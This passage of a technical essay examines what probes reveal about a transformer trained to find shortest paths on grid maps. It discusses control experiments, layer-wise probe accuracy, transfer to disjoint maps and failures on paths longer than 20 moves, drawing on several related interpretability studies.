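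Varying the size of the probe has a similar limit, because a probe too small to memorise much can still compute distance. One with ten hidden units can memorise much less than one with a thousand, but it has more than enough units to compute a grid distance. Still, if five units did almost as well as several hundred, the probe would probably be working from two numbers, such as the components of a displacement or of a vector whose length is the path distance. A steady improvement up to hundreds of units would suggest a more complicated code.

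Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that takes the probe's effort into account. It measures how many bits it takes to communicate the correct labels to someone who has only the hidden states. In one version, the probe learns from the examples in batches and pays for each new label according to the probability it gave that label beforehand:

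cost of a label = −log₂(probability of the correct class)

With ten classes, a probe that has learned nothing needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to encode each label. A probe that learns from few examples soon needs far fewer bits per label, so its total is smaller than that of a probe that needs many examples. On the maps, comparing totals could show whether the labels take fewer bits to encode given the hidden states than given the displacement alone. If they did, the hidden states would contain something useful beyond displacement. But a probe needs so few hidden units to compute grid distance that a low total alone would not show which quantity it had used.

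### Pairs that differ only in their detour

Recent controls often test a particular rival explanation. *Refit the Probe* studies small networks that have to keep track of things such as nested brackets, where the correct label depends partly on a token's position in the sequence. Its control swaps entire sequences of labels between inputs, so every position keeps its usual mix of labels. The paper repeats this with ten shuffles and three separately trained models. On the bracket task, the control probes scored about 24%, the same as the best guess from position alone, while the real probes scored 100%.

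*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when inserted into a run where the model answers directly. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. The probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

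The same idea works for distance if we shuffle path lengths among pairs of nodes with the same grid distance. A probe trained on these shuffled labels can still learn how long a path usually is at each grid distance, but not how much of a detour a particular pair requires. If the probe trained on the real labels does no better than this one on the disjoint map, it provides no evidence of information beyond grid distance.

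A more direct version scores the probe only on pairs with equal grid distance and different detours. At grid distance 3, pairs with detours of 0, 2, 4 and 6 moves belong to classes 2, 3, 4 and 5. If each class has the same number of pairs, a predictor that uses only grid distance gives every pair the same answer and is right 25% of the time. A probe with access to the remaining distance should do nearly as well on this set as on any other.

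Comparing pairs with the same displacement would be better still, since goals due east tend to have longer detours than goals to the north-east. There are plenty of such pairs. On a 50-by-50 map, 2,350 pairs have the displacement (+3, 0), and walls will lengthen the path between some of them. The number of open edges at the two nodes should also match, or the probe could use a small number of exits as a sign of a long path. The running example meets this condition because the wall between S and G leaves every edge at both nodes open.

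If most pairs on the training map have no detour, a probe can do well there with grid distance and may never learn to use the remaining distance, even when the hidden states contain it. A low score on this test would then reflect the probe's training rather than the model. To avoid this, a researcher could train a new probe on pairs from the same map, chosen so that each displacement occurs equally often with each detour. Displacement would then not help predict the detour, so the probe would have to use whatever the hidden states contain about walls.

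A high score on the disjoint map would be strong evidence that the probe reads path distance. The probe can compute grid distance from a displacement by itself, but it was not trained on the new map's walls, so any information about how they affect the path must come from the transformer. To score well, it would have to predict 3–4 moves for a displacement of (+3, 0) when the way is open, and 7–8 when a wall like the one in the example stands between the two nodes.

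## What accuracy at each layer can tell us

A test on pairs of nodes with equal displacement would show what information the probe uses at one layer. Tong and colleagues report accuracies for eight layers, with the highest in the "middle-to-late layers". The network's input already contains everything that determines the distance to the goal, so this pattern doesn't show that the network gradually gains information about that distance.

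### Why accuracy rises from layer to layer

The remaining distance depends on the start node, the goal and the map. With both nodes named in the question and the map in the weights, the distance is settled from the outset, just as the product of two numbers is settled once someone has written them down. Each layer then computes its hidden states from those of the layer before by a fixed rule, and a fixed rule cannot add information. Write d for the distance and H for the hidden states of all tokens taken together:

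information about d in H after layer ℓ ≤ information about d in H after layer ℓ−1

Information here means how much someone who knew the map could narrow down d by looking at H.

A probe is applied to only one token, but the information at that token can grow across layers because attention copies it from other tokens. For example, the colon's embedding is the same for every question, so it contains nothing about d. A single attention layer can copy vectors for both nodes to the colon, and if those vectors identify the nodes, the colon's hidden state then determines the distance. A probe could still fail to predict the distance, and it can succeed on a disjoint map only if the layers have turned the two identities into something that means the same on both maps.

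A rise in accuracy means that information reached the probed token, or that it took a form the probe can use. Both probably contribute to the climb from 32.78% at layer 1 to 86.29% at layer 5. Accuracy gains 25 points at layer 2, 19 at layer 3, 7 at layer 4 and 3 at layer 5. If attention delivered information about both nodes in one layer and the probe could use it immediately, accuracy would jump once and then stay level. The gradual rise suggests that several layers process the information after it arrives, though it may also arrive over several layers.

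Also measuring accuracy by layer on held-back paths from the training map would help to separate these effects. If the probe did well on those paths from layer 1 onwards and improved across layers only on the disjoint map, the middle layers would be converting information tied to particular nodes into a form common to both maps.

By layer 7, accuracy has fallen 4.7 points from its peak, so the probe makes about a third more mistakes. A fall this large is unlikely to be noise with 1,000 test paths, but it could be with 200.

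A real fall in probe accuracy at later layers would not show that the network had lost the distance. Each layer adds to the hidden state, and the addition can make the distance hard to detect, cancel it, or change its encoding so that a probe of limited size can't recover it. There is more reason to expect this after the last layer, where a token's hidden state serves only to predict the next token. At earlier layers, later tokens can also use that state through attention. At the colon, the next token is the name of the start node, which the format repeats, and at the start node it is the first move. Once the network has selected a move, the distance is no longer needed for the prediction, so it could fade from the hidden state even if the network had used it a few layers earlier.

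### Distance, displacement or a plan

The middle-to-late peak is compatible with three accounts of what those layers do, and each predicts something that researchers could measure.

Tong and colleagues favour an account in which the layers compute the remaining distance, taking walls into account, and the last layers use it to choose a move. If so, the probe's accuracy on pairs of nodes that differ only in their detour should rise at the same layers as its overall accuracy. With four equally common classes, accuracy on these pairs would start near 25%.

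The model may instead compute only the displacement between the two nodes, by looking up their positions and subtracting one from the other. The MLP probe would then add up the horizontal and vertical separations itself. In that case, the accuracy of linear probes for the two signed parts of the displacement should rise at the same layers as the distance probe's accuracy. Accuracy on pairs that differ only in their detour would stay near 25% at every layer.

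The layers may instead encode a plan, such as a list of moves or a few nodes along the route, and the probe may compute the plan's length. If so, probes trained to predict the fifth or tenth upcoming move should succeed at the same layers or earlier. Their targets would have to be the moves the model goes on to write, because the model could have planned any of several shortest paths.

Different accounts may be true at different depths. The probe is right 76.58% of the time at layer 3, and the next two layers add 9.7 points. If about three quarters of the test pairs had no detour, displacement alone could explain the accuracy at layer 3, and the later gain might come from information about walls. Much of this could be checked without training another probe, by splitting the test paths into those with and without a detour and plotting accuracy by layer for each group. If only displacement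 is available to the probe, accuracy on paths with a detour should stay low across layers.

### What layer 0 changes

In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) probe an eight-layer transformer at nine points, from layer 0, which they define as the input embedding, to layer 8. Layer 0 has two possible meanings in Tong and colleagues' table, and each leads to a different reading of the whole accuracy profile.

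If layer 0 is the embedding, no information has passed between tokens there. The 35.94% is then a baseline that shows the accuracy the probe gets from the identity of the token it reads and the uneven mix of classes. The first layer adds nothing the probe can use, and accuracy peaks after the fifth of eight layers. Accuracy would then start to fall while one layer remains that could still use the distance.

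If layer 0 is the first layer's output, attention has already run once by that point. The 35.94% accuracy may then reflect partial information about both nodes, and the profile has no baseline from before the network's computation. The peak would come after the sixth layer. Layer 7 would be the end of the network, where only next-token prediction remains, so a drop in accuracy there would be much less surprising.

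### Random walks with a fixed end

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes how a small transformer can build a representation of its world and then use it to predict the next move. The walkers move at random on a grid but must reach a fixed endpoint after exactly 20 steps. In the first of three versions, the walker must return to its start at (0,0). In the second, it must finish at either (−4,0) or (4,0), with equal chances. In the third, it must return to its start on a grid with obstacles at (±1,0) and (±3,0). Separate transformers with one or two layers learned to predict the next move in each version from the opening moves of a walk.

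For a walker with a known endpoint, the best possible prediction depends on just two things: where the walker is and how many steps it has taken. The order of the earlier moves makes no difference. Position and time are therefore a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that keeps everything useful for predicting the future. For the walker that returns to its start on the open grid, the probabilities have a simple form. Let the walker be at (x,y) with r steps left, and let u = x + y and v = x − y. Every move changes both u and v by one, up or down, and

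probability of a move = ¼ (1 − u·Δu/r)(1 − v·Δv/r)

where Δu and Δv are the changes, each +1 or −1. After the moves E E E W N S, the walker is at (2,0) with 14 steps left, so u and v are both 2. A move west lowers both and has probability ¼ × (8/7)², or about 33%. A move east has probability 18%, and north and south have 24% each. The pull towards home is still weak because there is plenty of time.

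Predicting only the next move requires less information than the full statistic. A walker back at (0,0) is equally likely to go in any direction whether it has taken two steps or six, although the rest of the walk will differ between the two cases. On the grid with obstacles, a walker at (−2,0), (0,0) or (2,0) can only go north or south, so these three positions also give the same prediction for the next move.

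The paper fitted linear probes to the hidden states at several stages, including straight after attention and after the feed-forward step. It scored them by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The probes predicted x/t, y/t and log t, where t is the number of steps taken. After attention, R² on held-out combinations of position and time was between 0.84 and 0.99 in all 36 transformers. After the feed-forward step, it was between 0.64 and 0.86 for the two walkers without obstacles and between 0.08 and 0.75 for the walker with obstacles.

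A good probe score shows only that a quantity is present in the hidden state. A reverse fit, which predicted the hidden states from the three targets, gave an R² of 0.86 to 0.99, so position and time account for most of the variance in the hidden state after attention. This holds even on the grid with obstacles, where predicting the next move doesn't require the model to tell the three positions apart.

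The first attention layer gives roughly equal weight to all moves so far and averages the vectors it copies from them. Each vector has one part for the move's direction and another for its place in the sequence. East and west have opposite direction parts, as do north and south, so opposite moves cancel and the average is the walker's displacement from the start divided by the number of steps. For E E E W N S, this is (2/6, 0). The parts for place in the sequence average to a value that depends only on t, which is how the model tracks the number of steps.

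Transformers trained on different versions learn almost the same arrangement of hidden states. The paper compares them with a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of hidden states are identical except for rotation and scale. After attention, the well-trained networks score 0.95 to 0.97 across versions, about as high as two networks trained on the same version. The feed-forward step then specialises each network to its own walker. During this step, similarity between the networks for the returning walker without obstacles and the one-layer networks for the walker with obstacles drops from 0.82 to 0.43.

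If something like this happened over the eight layers of Tong and colleagues' model, the middle layers would hold a general description of the situation and the last ones would turn it into a choice of move, so probe accuracy would fall late in the network. The fall in the map experiment is much smaller than some of those in the walkers' networks, but the probes were different. An MLP probe can read some of the curved structure that a linear probe misses, so its accuracy should drop less.

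The comparison is limited partly because the walkers' networks have only one or two layers, so they can show a change between steps inside a layer but not where it would occur in a deep network. The walkers also have no reason to take a shortest path, and the networks never have to recall a large map from the names of two nodes. The study doesn't test the networks on unfamiliar conditions either. The similarity of 0.95 to 0.97 is between separate networks, so it doesn't show that a single network uses one code for several maps.

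The shared description also contains position and time, but not distance around obstacles. If anything, this favours the view that the probe reads displacement, because a transformer can get displacement from a string of moves with a single round of averaging. At the colon, however, there are no moves to average yet, so the model would have to get displacement from what it has stored about the two nodes, which could take more layers.

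The same paper reports results for 60 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. They predicted the moves as well as the transformers did, and probes could recover position and time from their memory. But the memory mixed position and time with other information, and the two did not stand out at any separate stage. How probe accuracy varies by layer therefore depends on the network's design as well as the task.

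### Peaks in other models

Probe accuracy rises similarly in a deeper transformer. Baumgartner and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on random walks and used linear probes to predict each node's coordinates on a 4 by 4 grid. R² rose from 0.15 at layer 1 to about 0.93 at layer 8. In layers 11 and 12, the hidden states followed the grid less closely and grouped nodes by their available moves. The four central nodes, which allow all four moves, formed one cluster.

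They also checked the timing without probes. They set the hidden states of all past direction words to zero at the input to one layer, then had the model complete a loop. On loops of four to twelve moves, the model failed almost completely when they did this in the early layers, but was always right when they did it at layer 8 or later. By then the information from the moves had reached other tokens, so the rise in probe accuracy coincided with a change in which hidden states the model needed.

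Baumgartner and colleagues' models trained on shortest paths had no such clean map and depended on the direction words through all 12 layers. This is a reason for caution about Tong and colleagues' model, which also learned shortest paths. But that model trained on random walks first, while Baumgartner and colleagues' models started with shortest paths. One of these later trained on shortest-path questions whose context was a random walk.

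An older study shows how much the layer with peak accuracy depends on what the probe is trained to detect. In 2023, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes to detect each wall of a maze from the hidden state of one token, the marker after which the model writes its path. In their best model, which has 12 layers, accuracy was highest at layer 2 and declined later. Five of their models had probes that were more than 90% accurate, and the best layer was layer 2 in four of them and layer 3 in the other. Some of this accuracy required no information about the particular maze, because the outer walls are always there and account for 24 of the 144 probes on a 6 by 6 maze.

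An early peak makes sense for walls, because the prompt lists the connections one by one and attention only has to copy them to the marker. A path length depends on many connections, so it should appear in later layers. Tong and colleagues' later peak fits this, but a model that needs several layers to recall two positions from its weights would also produce one.

The fall in probe accuracy in the late layers may also develop during training. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a six-layer transformer to predict the moves of agents that visit coloured cells in a 7 by 7 grid world. At each moment an agent pursues one of four subgoals, each a pair of colours to visit in order. The training data do not name the subgoal, so the model has to infer it from the agent's behaviour.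 Linear probes identified the subgoal about 30% of the time in the early layers (guessing would give about 25%) and about 50% of the time from the middle of the network onwards. Their accuracy fell near the output, but only in models trained for more than 100,000 steps.

The architecture was the same throughout, so longer training must have changed what the last layers did with the subgoal. Probing a series of checkpoints from Tong and colleagues' shortest-path training could show whether the fall in accuracy they found developed the same way.

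Kobayashi and colleagues also found that the best layer for reading a quantity may not be the best for changing it. They steered agents towards a chosen subgoal by adding a learned linear change to the hidden states. This worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could still read the subgoal in later layers. They attribute this to the model needing several layers to turn a subgoal into a move.

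Arghal and colleagues probed three layers of GPT-OSS-20B for the contents of its grid and also found a peak in the middle, so the pattern is not limited to small models trained on one task. Accuracy can peak this way for positions, walls, subgoals and the contents of cells, which makes a middle peak weak evidence that a model computes distance in particular.

### How much depth a distance may need

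Theoretical work suggests why distance might appear only after several layers. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) study the simpler question of whether any path joins two nodes. They prove that an idealised transformer with L layers can answer this for every pair of nodes if the graph's diameter, the largest shortest-path distance between any two connected nodes, is at most 3 to the power L. They also prove that any such network with non-negative weights fails on some graph whose diameter is one step above that limit.

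The number three comes from how attention combines lists of neighbours. In a corridor of nodes numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each node starts with a list of itself and its neighbours, so node 0 has {0, 1} and node 2 has {1, 2, 3}. Both lists contain node 1, so attention can link nodes 0 and 2 and copy node 2's list to node 0, whose list then extends to node 3. In the next layer, node 0's list overlaps with node 6's, which by then runs from 3 to 9. Copying that list extends node 0's reach to node 9, so each layer triples the reach. The same process can be described with a matrix A that has a 1 for every pair of neighbours and for every node paired with itself, and 0 elsewhere. The entry for two nodes in A to the power k is positive exactly when a path of at most k steps joins them, and one layer can turn A into its cube.

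Two layers can detect connections of up to 9 steps and three layers up to 27, so paths of 20 steps need at least three layers. This limit also held in practice for networks trained on random graphs. Two-layer networks were at least 99% accurate only on pairs within 9 steps, and three-layer networks only on pairs within 27. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9. In this setting, finding a distance is at least as hard as finding a connection, because a network that distinguishes a distance of 20 from no connection has already detected the connection.

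We can work out what this would look like in a layer profile. Take the mix of path lengths estimated earlier, in which each length from 1 to 20 is as common as it is long. Suppose the probe classifies every path within reach correctly and puts all the others in the most common class, 19–20:

| Layers completed | Reach in steps | Share of paths within reach | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3% | 21% |
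| 2 | 9 | 21% | 40% |
| 3 | 27 | 100% | 100% |

Tong and colleagues' probe improves more gradually. If their layer 0 is the embedding, its accuracy after one, two and three layers is 33%, 58% and 77%. If layer 0 is the first layer's output, it is 36%, 33% and 58%. Either way, the probe does better after one layer than tracing edges would allow, provided the estimated mix is about right. Some of that accuracy must then have another source, perhaps rough information about where the nodes lie. Measuring accuracy by layer separately for each path length would be a better test. If the network traces edges, accuracy should peak at earlier layers for nearby goals than for distant ones.

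But this theory is hard to apply to the map experiment. Ye and colleagues give their network the graph as input, with a row for each node that lists its neighbours, and every row can attend to every other. In the map experiment, the map is in the weights, so training may already have done some of the computation that the idealised network has to do in its layers.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe node vectors that reflect how many steps apart the nodes are. Such vectors would have this effect. If a model stored each edge as a separate fact, finding a path of ℓ steps would take ℓ lookups in a row. The researchers argue that learning to chain these lookups without guidance at each step should take time that grows exponentially with ℓ. The vectors reduce the chain to a single step. A model that has them could estimate a distance of 20 soon after both nodes' vectors reached the same token,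 without three layers of tracing.

Memorising a graph does not always produce such vectors, however. Reddy and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers that memorised the neighbours in graphs of 60 nodes almost perfectly. They then measured whether nodes further apart in the graph also had more distant hidden states in the last layer, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two orders agree and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.04 for chains and cycles, 0.33 for random graphs in which every node has three edges, and 0.63 for "small-world" graphs, which combine local links with a few random shortcuts. The pattern was similar when the models learned from walks of eight nodes.

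Reddy and colleagues argue that the distances appear only when the nodes are hard to interchange. In a cycle, every node has the same role, so the model can give the nodes arbitrary codes and still predict each node's neighbours. A grid with irregularly blocked edges has few interchangeable nodes, which should favour a geometric code, but they did not test such a grid.

With the released checkpoints, a researcher could correlate the distances between node-name embeddings on one of Tong and colleagues' maps with the remaining distances between those nodes, using only pairs with the same grid distance. A clear correlation would mean that the model has information about walls before its first layer runs. The rise in probe accuracy across layers would then show when the probe can use that information at the chosen token.

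## Reuse on new maps and at longer distances

Tong and colleagues take the probe's success on a second map as support for "reusable" distance-based heuristics. A rule such as "move to the neighbour nearest the goal" can be reused on other maps and from further away than in training. The model does well on other maps but much worse over longer distances, so an account of what the probe found has to fit both results.

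### What a disjoint map rules out

Memorised distances between particular nodes can't help the probe on a disjoint map, because none of those nodes occur there. The test maps also differ from the training map in size and in which edges are blocked, so memorising the training map's blocked edges doesn't help either.

Tong and colleagues argue that their maps also allow a stricter test than natural language does. Leaving the word "run" out of training doesn't make it entirely new, because the model may give it a vector close to that of "walk". But disjoint maps could have the same weakness, because nodes with different names can still have similar vectors. If the node at column 10, row 12 has a similar vector on every map, some of what the probe learned about that node would carry over to new maps.

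An MLP probe can also transfer to a new map by learning a formula. If the hidden states encode displacement the same way on both maps, the probe has to learn the formula for grid distance, |x| + |y|, only once. Its accuracy on the disjoint map is good evidence that the model encodes something the same way on both maps, but that could be displacement instead of remaining distance.

### How random walks could give the maps a common code

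The test map was new to the probe but not to the transformer, which had learned all the maps in the random-walk stage. Tong and colleagues had to include the test map in that stage because the vector for an untrained node name is random, so the question would have given the model no information about where the two nodes lie. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) describes a similar precaution. Its models trained on 5 by 5 and 6 by 6 mazes placed inside a 7 by 7 lattice, so their training data included every coordinate token used in the test on full 7 by 7 mazes.

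The maps have separate node names but use the same four compass letters, which gives the model a reason to represent positions in the same way on all of them. Suppose that it represents the node at column x and row y as the vector

code = x·e + y·n + c

where e and n are the same on every map and c differs from map to map. A move east then adds e on any map, so the model needs only one rule per compass letter to keep track of where it is. If each map had its own e and n, it would need four new rules for each map. Subtracting the current node's code from the goal's removes c:

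code of goal − code of current node = Δx·e + Δy·n

Here Δx and Δy are the two components of the displacement. The result is 3e for nodes S and G in the walled example, as it is for any goal three columns due east on any map. The model could therefore have a common code for displacement before its first shortest-path question. This is plausible because the small transformers in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* also learned to add up directions when trained only on random walks.

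The same argument doesn't work for walls. The difference between the two codes is 3e whether or not a wall separates S and G, and the letter E has the same effect on every map, while the walls differ from map to map. A common code for remaining distance would need some other cause, so claiming that one exists is a stronger claim than claiming a common code for displacement.

Studies of memorised graphs give mixed evidence on whether random walks would produce useful positions. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that node vectors came to reflect distances even in models trained only on single edges. They then trained such a model to name the first node of a path, and it did so accurately for paths it had not been trained on. The map experiment also trains on the graph first and the paths later. However, on small graphs the models could fit a lookup table of neighbours in two training steps,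 while the node vectors took about 100 steps to reflect distances. Tong and colleagues decided how many random walks to use by watching the share of valid paths level off. That shows that the model had learned which edges are open, but not whether it had organised the nodes by distance.

Reddy and colleagues' results give a reason for doubt, because their transformers often memorised a graph without recording its distances. Even when the models learned from eight-node walks, the highest correlation between graph distances and hidden-state distances was only 0.52, for small-world graphs. But these walks listed only node names, without the compass letters that could encourage a common set of axes. It is therefore hard to tell from either study how the random-walk stage affected Tong and colleagues' model.

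### Probing the random-walk checkpoint

Training the same kind of probe on the random-walk checkpoint that Tong and colleagues released would test this. On shortest-path questions, that checkpoint's rate of valid paths was 1.0 and its rate of shortest paths was 0.00. They also measured the model's loss on unseen shortest paths before and after shortest-path training, and the two distributions did not overlap.

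These results show that the model did not learn to write shortest paths from random walks, but its hidden states may still have encoded the distance to the goal. A model that imitated its long training walks well would write long routes even if it encoded the distance exactly.

A probe on this checkpoint would separate what the random walks contributed from what shortest-path training added. The most useful results would be the probe's accuracy on new paths from the training map, on paths from the disjoint map, and on pairs of nodes from the disjoint map that differ only in their detour, where chance accuracy is about 25%.

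| Result on the random-walk checkpoint | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| High on both maps, about 25% on pairs that differ only in detour | Random walks gave the maps a common code for displacement, and the probe computes grid distance |
| High on both maps and on pairs that differ only in detour | Random walks gave the model information about path length, including the effect of walls, before it had learned to write short paths |
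| High on the training map, low on the disjoint map | Random walks gave each map its own code, and shortest-path training made the codes more alike |
| Low on both maps | Shortest-path training added the information or put it into a form the probe can use |

Tong and colleagues' account would have the strongest support if the probe on the random-walk checkpoint failed on the disjoint map and the probe on the fully trained model also passed the test with equal displacements. Practice on one map would then have produced a code for distance that works on another. If the probe on the random-walk checkpoint were already about 86% accurate on the disjoint map, shortest-path training would have had little to do with the result they report.

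A low score would need a further check, because the goal has little influence on the first move of a long random walk, so the model may not yet have brought information about the goal to the colon. A researcher could give the probe the hidden states of both node names together. If this probe did well and the probe at the colon did not, the model would have learned the positions from the random walks, and learned from shortest-path training to compare them before its first move.

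### Success on new maps

The model itself transfers well to new maps. Tong and colleagues report that, on paths no longer than those in training, it wrote one of the shortest paths more than 90% of the time on maps it had not practised. When trained on 20% of the available records, each a question with one answer, it averaged 94% over three disjoint maps, though the rate on one of them could have been as low as 82%. On paths of this length, the best model also did about equally well on disjoint maps and on nodes held back from its own training map.

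This supports the idea that the model uses something common to all the maps. But a common code left over from the random walks can't fully explain the results, because success depended heavily on which shortest paths the model practised. When the questions used only 4% of the training map's nodes, success on the disjoint maps was between 8% and 29%, depending on how many different goals each start node was paired with. With 32% of the nodes, it was between 47% and 91%. The number of records was about the same throughout, and the random-walk stage had already covered all the maps, so a code from that stage would have been available in every case.

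A 4% sample contains 80 nodes, which form 6,320 ordered pairs. On an open grid there are only 840 displacements of 1 to 20 moves, so even this sample could include many of them. If the model had precise coordinates for every node and only had to learn how to use them, 80 nodes might have been enough. Tong and colleagues suggest that practising every combination of a few nodes leads the model to memorise the answers. They compare this to learning all the sums of 1, 2 and 3 without learning to add. Another possibility is that the coordinates are imprecise, so the model needs practice in many parts of the map before it can use them elsewhere.

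Training on many different questions also helped more than training on many answers to the same questions. At a low training budget, the model reached 94% when every record was a new question, but only 82% with fewer questions and 32 answers for each. Both results fit a rule that has to work from many places, but they don't show whether that rule uses remaining distance, displacement or a planned route.

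### Failure on longer paths

In the length-scaling tests, success fell steeply once shortest paths had more than 20 moves. The decline was almost the same on the training map and on disjoint maps, so unfamiliar nodes are not the cause. Whatever the model reuses across maps seems to work only over limited distances.

Tong and colleagues considered two reasons for the decline. Longer paths may simply contain more difficult stretches, or the model may be unable to join stretches that it can solve separately. To tell these apart, they split each long path into two parts of at most 20 moves and asked for each part as a separate question. The success rate on whole paths is then

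P(whole) = P(whole, given both parts solved) × P(both parts solved) + P(whole, but not both parts solved)

| | 21–30 moves | 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path solved | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Both parts solved separately | 0.846 | 0.796 |
| Whole path solved, given both parts solved | 0.811 | 0.589 |
| Whole path solved, but not both parts | 0.082 | 0.061 |

The model solves both parts nearly as often in the longer group as in the shorter one, but when it can solve both parts, it is less likely to solve the whole path in the longer group. If its success rate on those paths had stayed at 0.811, its overall success rate in the longer group would have been 0.811 × 0.796 + 0.061, or about 0.71. The actual overall rate is 0.53, so nearly three quarters of the fall from 0.774 comes from paths whose parts the model can solve. Tong and colleagues call this "recursive instability".

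Results on the separate questions imperfectly predict results on the whole path. In the group of 21 to 30 moves, the model failed at least one part in 15.4% of cases, but it still solved the whole path in about 53% of those (8.2% of all cases). One reason may be that long paths often have several shortest routes, and the model does not have to pass through the node where the researchers split the path.

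### Why a distance-based rule should recover

A rule that depends only on remaining distance works the same way however the model reached its current node. If the shortest path is 35 moves and the model makes the first 15 correctly, the goal is 20 moves away, just as it would be in a new question starting from that node. The model solves about 90% of such 20-move questions, so it should finish the long path about as often from there, and any extra failures should come from the first 15 moves.

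Tong and colleagues claim that the heuristics can be reused for spatial transfer, so failure on longer paths doesn't directly contradict their claim. But their example of a heuristic, moving to an adjacent node towards the goal, has no built-in length limit. If the model uses that heuristic, something must stop it from working on longer paths.

A learned rule can have a limited range even when a network applies the same weights at each step. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies simplified transformers that run one block of layers several times to find which nodes of a graph are connected. A block trained with three loops on chains of four nodes found every connection in chains of 16 nodes when it ran for six loops. It missed connections with fewer loops and reported false ones with more.

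The false connections come from a small bias that grows with each loop. Suppose that after the K loops used in training, the part of the output that depends on the graph has shrunk to a fraction q of its proper size. Yang and colleagues' formula implies that after T loops the fraction is

q^((3^T − 1)/(3^K − 1))

If K is 3 and q is 0.9, the fraction is 0.72 after four loops, 0.38 after five and 0.05 after six. By the sixth loop, a 10% bias that did little harm in training has removed most of the information about the graph.

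A model can therefore fail beyond its training range and still have learned a reusable rule. But a rule that estimates the distance afresh at every node should be less vulnerable to errors building up, because a wrong move makes the route longer without making the next estimate worse. If errors do build up along the model's paths, the model is probably carrying something forward from move to move, such as a running position or a plan.

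Other networks learn shortest-path rules that extend much further. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues study networks that pass information between neighbouring nodes. They prove that such a network carries out steps of the Bellman–Ford algorithm if training minimises its errors along with a penalty on the number of weights it uses. In each step, a node compares its current distance estimate with each neighbour's estimate plus the length of the edge between them, and keeps the smallest. A few training graphs are enough, and the trained networks also worked on graphs unlike those in training. However, these networks have two advantages that Tong and colleagues' transformer lacks: their design closely matches the algorithm, and they receive the graph as input.

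### Long distances or late positions

The model's estimates of distance may fail beyond 20 moves. Shortest-path training never required larger estimates, so they might stop increasing there. Neighbours 34 and 36 moves from the goal would then get the same estimate. But the estimates can't fail completely, because the model solves more than half the paths of 31 to 40 moves. If they did, the model would have to guess the first 15 moves of a 35-move path. Even if two of the four directions were correct at every node, it would guess all 15 correctly only about once in 33,000 attempts.

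The problem may instead come from the number of tokens already written. In training, shortest-path answers end by the 27th token of the sequence, counting the question and markers. The model was trained on later positions in the much longer random walks, but never for shortest paths. Shortest-path training may also have impaired the model's skills at those later positions, such as keeping to open edges on long routes.

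Nevermann and Gros (2026) show in *Distance generalization in transformers* that a similar problem can arise from the gap between two tokens. They trained transformers with eight layers and eight attention heads to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then tested them on other delays. Every position in the sequence had occurred in training, so only the gap was new. All the models did well within the trained range. Outside it, models without positional encoding did best, and models with rotary positional encoding, which Tong and colleagues also use, did worst.

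In the map task, the gap between the latest move and the goal's name near the start grows with each move, reaching 22 tokens after 20 moves and 32 after 30. The random walks included gaps of this size, but experience on one task may not help on another. When Nevermann and Gros trained models on two copying tasks together, with longer delays for one, the rotary models mostly got worse at delays outside each task's own range.

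The success rates can't show whether long distances or late positions cause the failures, because every long path has equally many moves of both kinds. On a path of 35 moves, the first 15 begin with more than 20 moves left, and the last 15 come after the 20th move. Failures do seem to increase with the number of these moves. Suppose that all lengths within a group are equally common and that, on paths whose parts the model can solve, each move beyond 20 adds the same risk of failure. A risk of about 3.8% per extra move matches the observed success rate of 0.811 for the shorter group, and about 3.4% matches 0.589 for the longer one. A fixed risk for every move on the path fits less well, because it would have to rise from 0.8% to 1.5% between the groups.

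These failures look systematic rather than random. Tong and colleagues sampled ten paths for each question and kept the shortest, which helped, but success still declined with length. If each attempt at a path of 31 to 40 moves had an independent 53% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. The evidence is limited, though, because the method may sometimes have picked a path that was short only because it stopped before the goal.

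The kinds of errors suggest that poor distance estimates aren't the only problem. On questions with shortest paths of 40 to 50 moves, 45% of the failures were routes that reached the goal but were too long. Another 49% never reached it, and 6% included an invalid move. A model whose estimates failed only at long range should take extra moves at first but still reach the goal once it came close. Routes that never reached the goal fit a model that loses track of its position, or one that has learned to end its answers after about 20 moves. The lengths of the failed routes would help distinguish these two explanations.

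Some evidence from mazes suggests that a model's internal map can work outside its training range. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which maze-solving transformers could reason with more internal features active at once than in training. If the map model can do the same, its handling of longer sequences is more likely to be a weak point than its map.

### Probes and tests for the missing range

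Tong and colleagues probed only path lengths from 1 to 20, which leaves out the distances where the model starts to fail. A better test would cover remaining distances from 21 to 40 at an early position in the sequence. Their probe can't do this because its highest class is 19–20, and it might put every longer path in that class whether or not the model's estimate keeps growing. A probe that outputs a number, trained on distances up to 20, would show whether the model encodes longer distances in the same way. Another trained on distances up to 40 would show whether the model encodes them at all.

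The opposite test would use late positions with fewer than 20 moves left. After 30 correct moves on a path of 35, a probe trained on early positions should predict 5 moves. If it predicts something else, the late position may have changed how the hidden states represent distance. If the probe is right but the model makes wrong moves, the errors come from how the model uses the distance or from another part of the computation.

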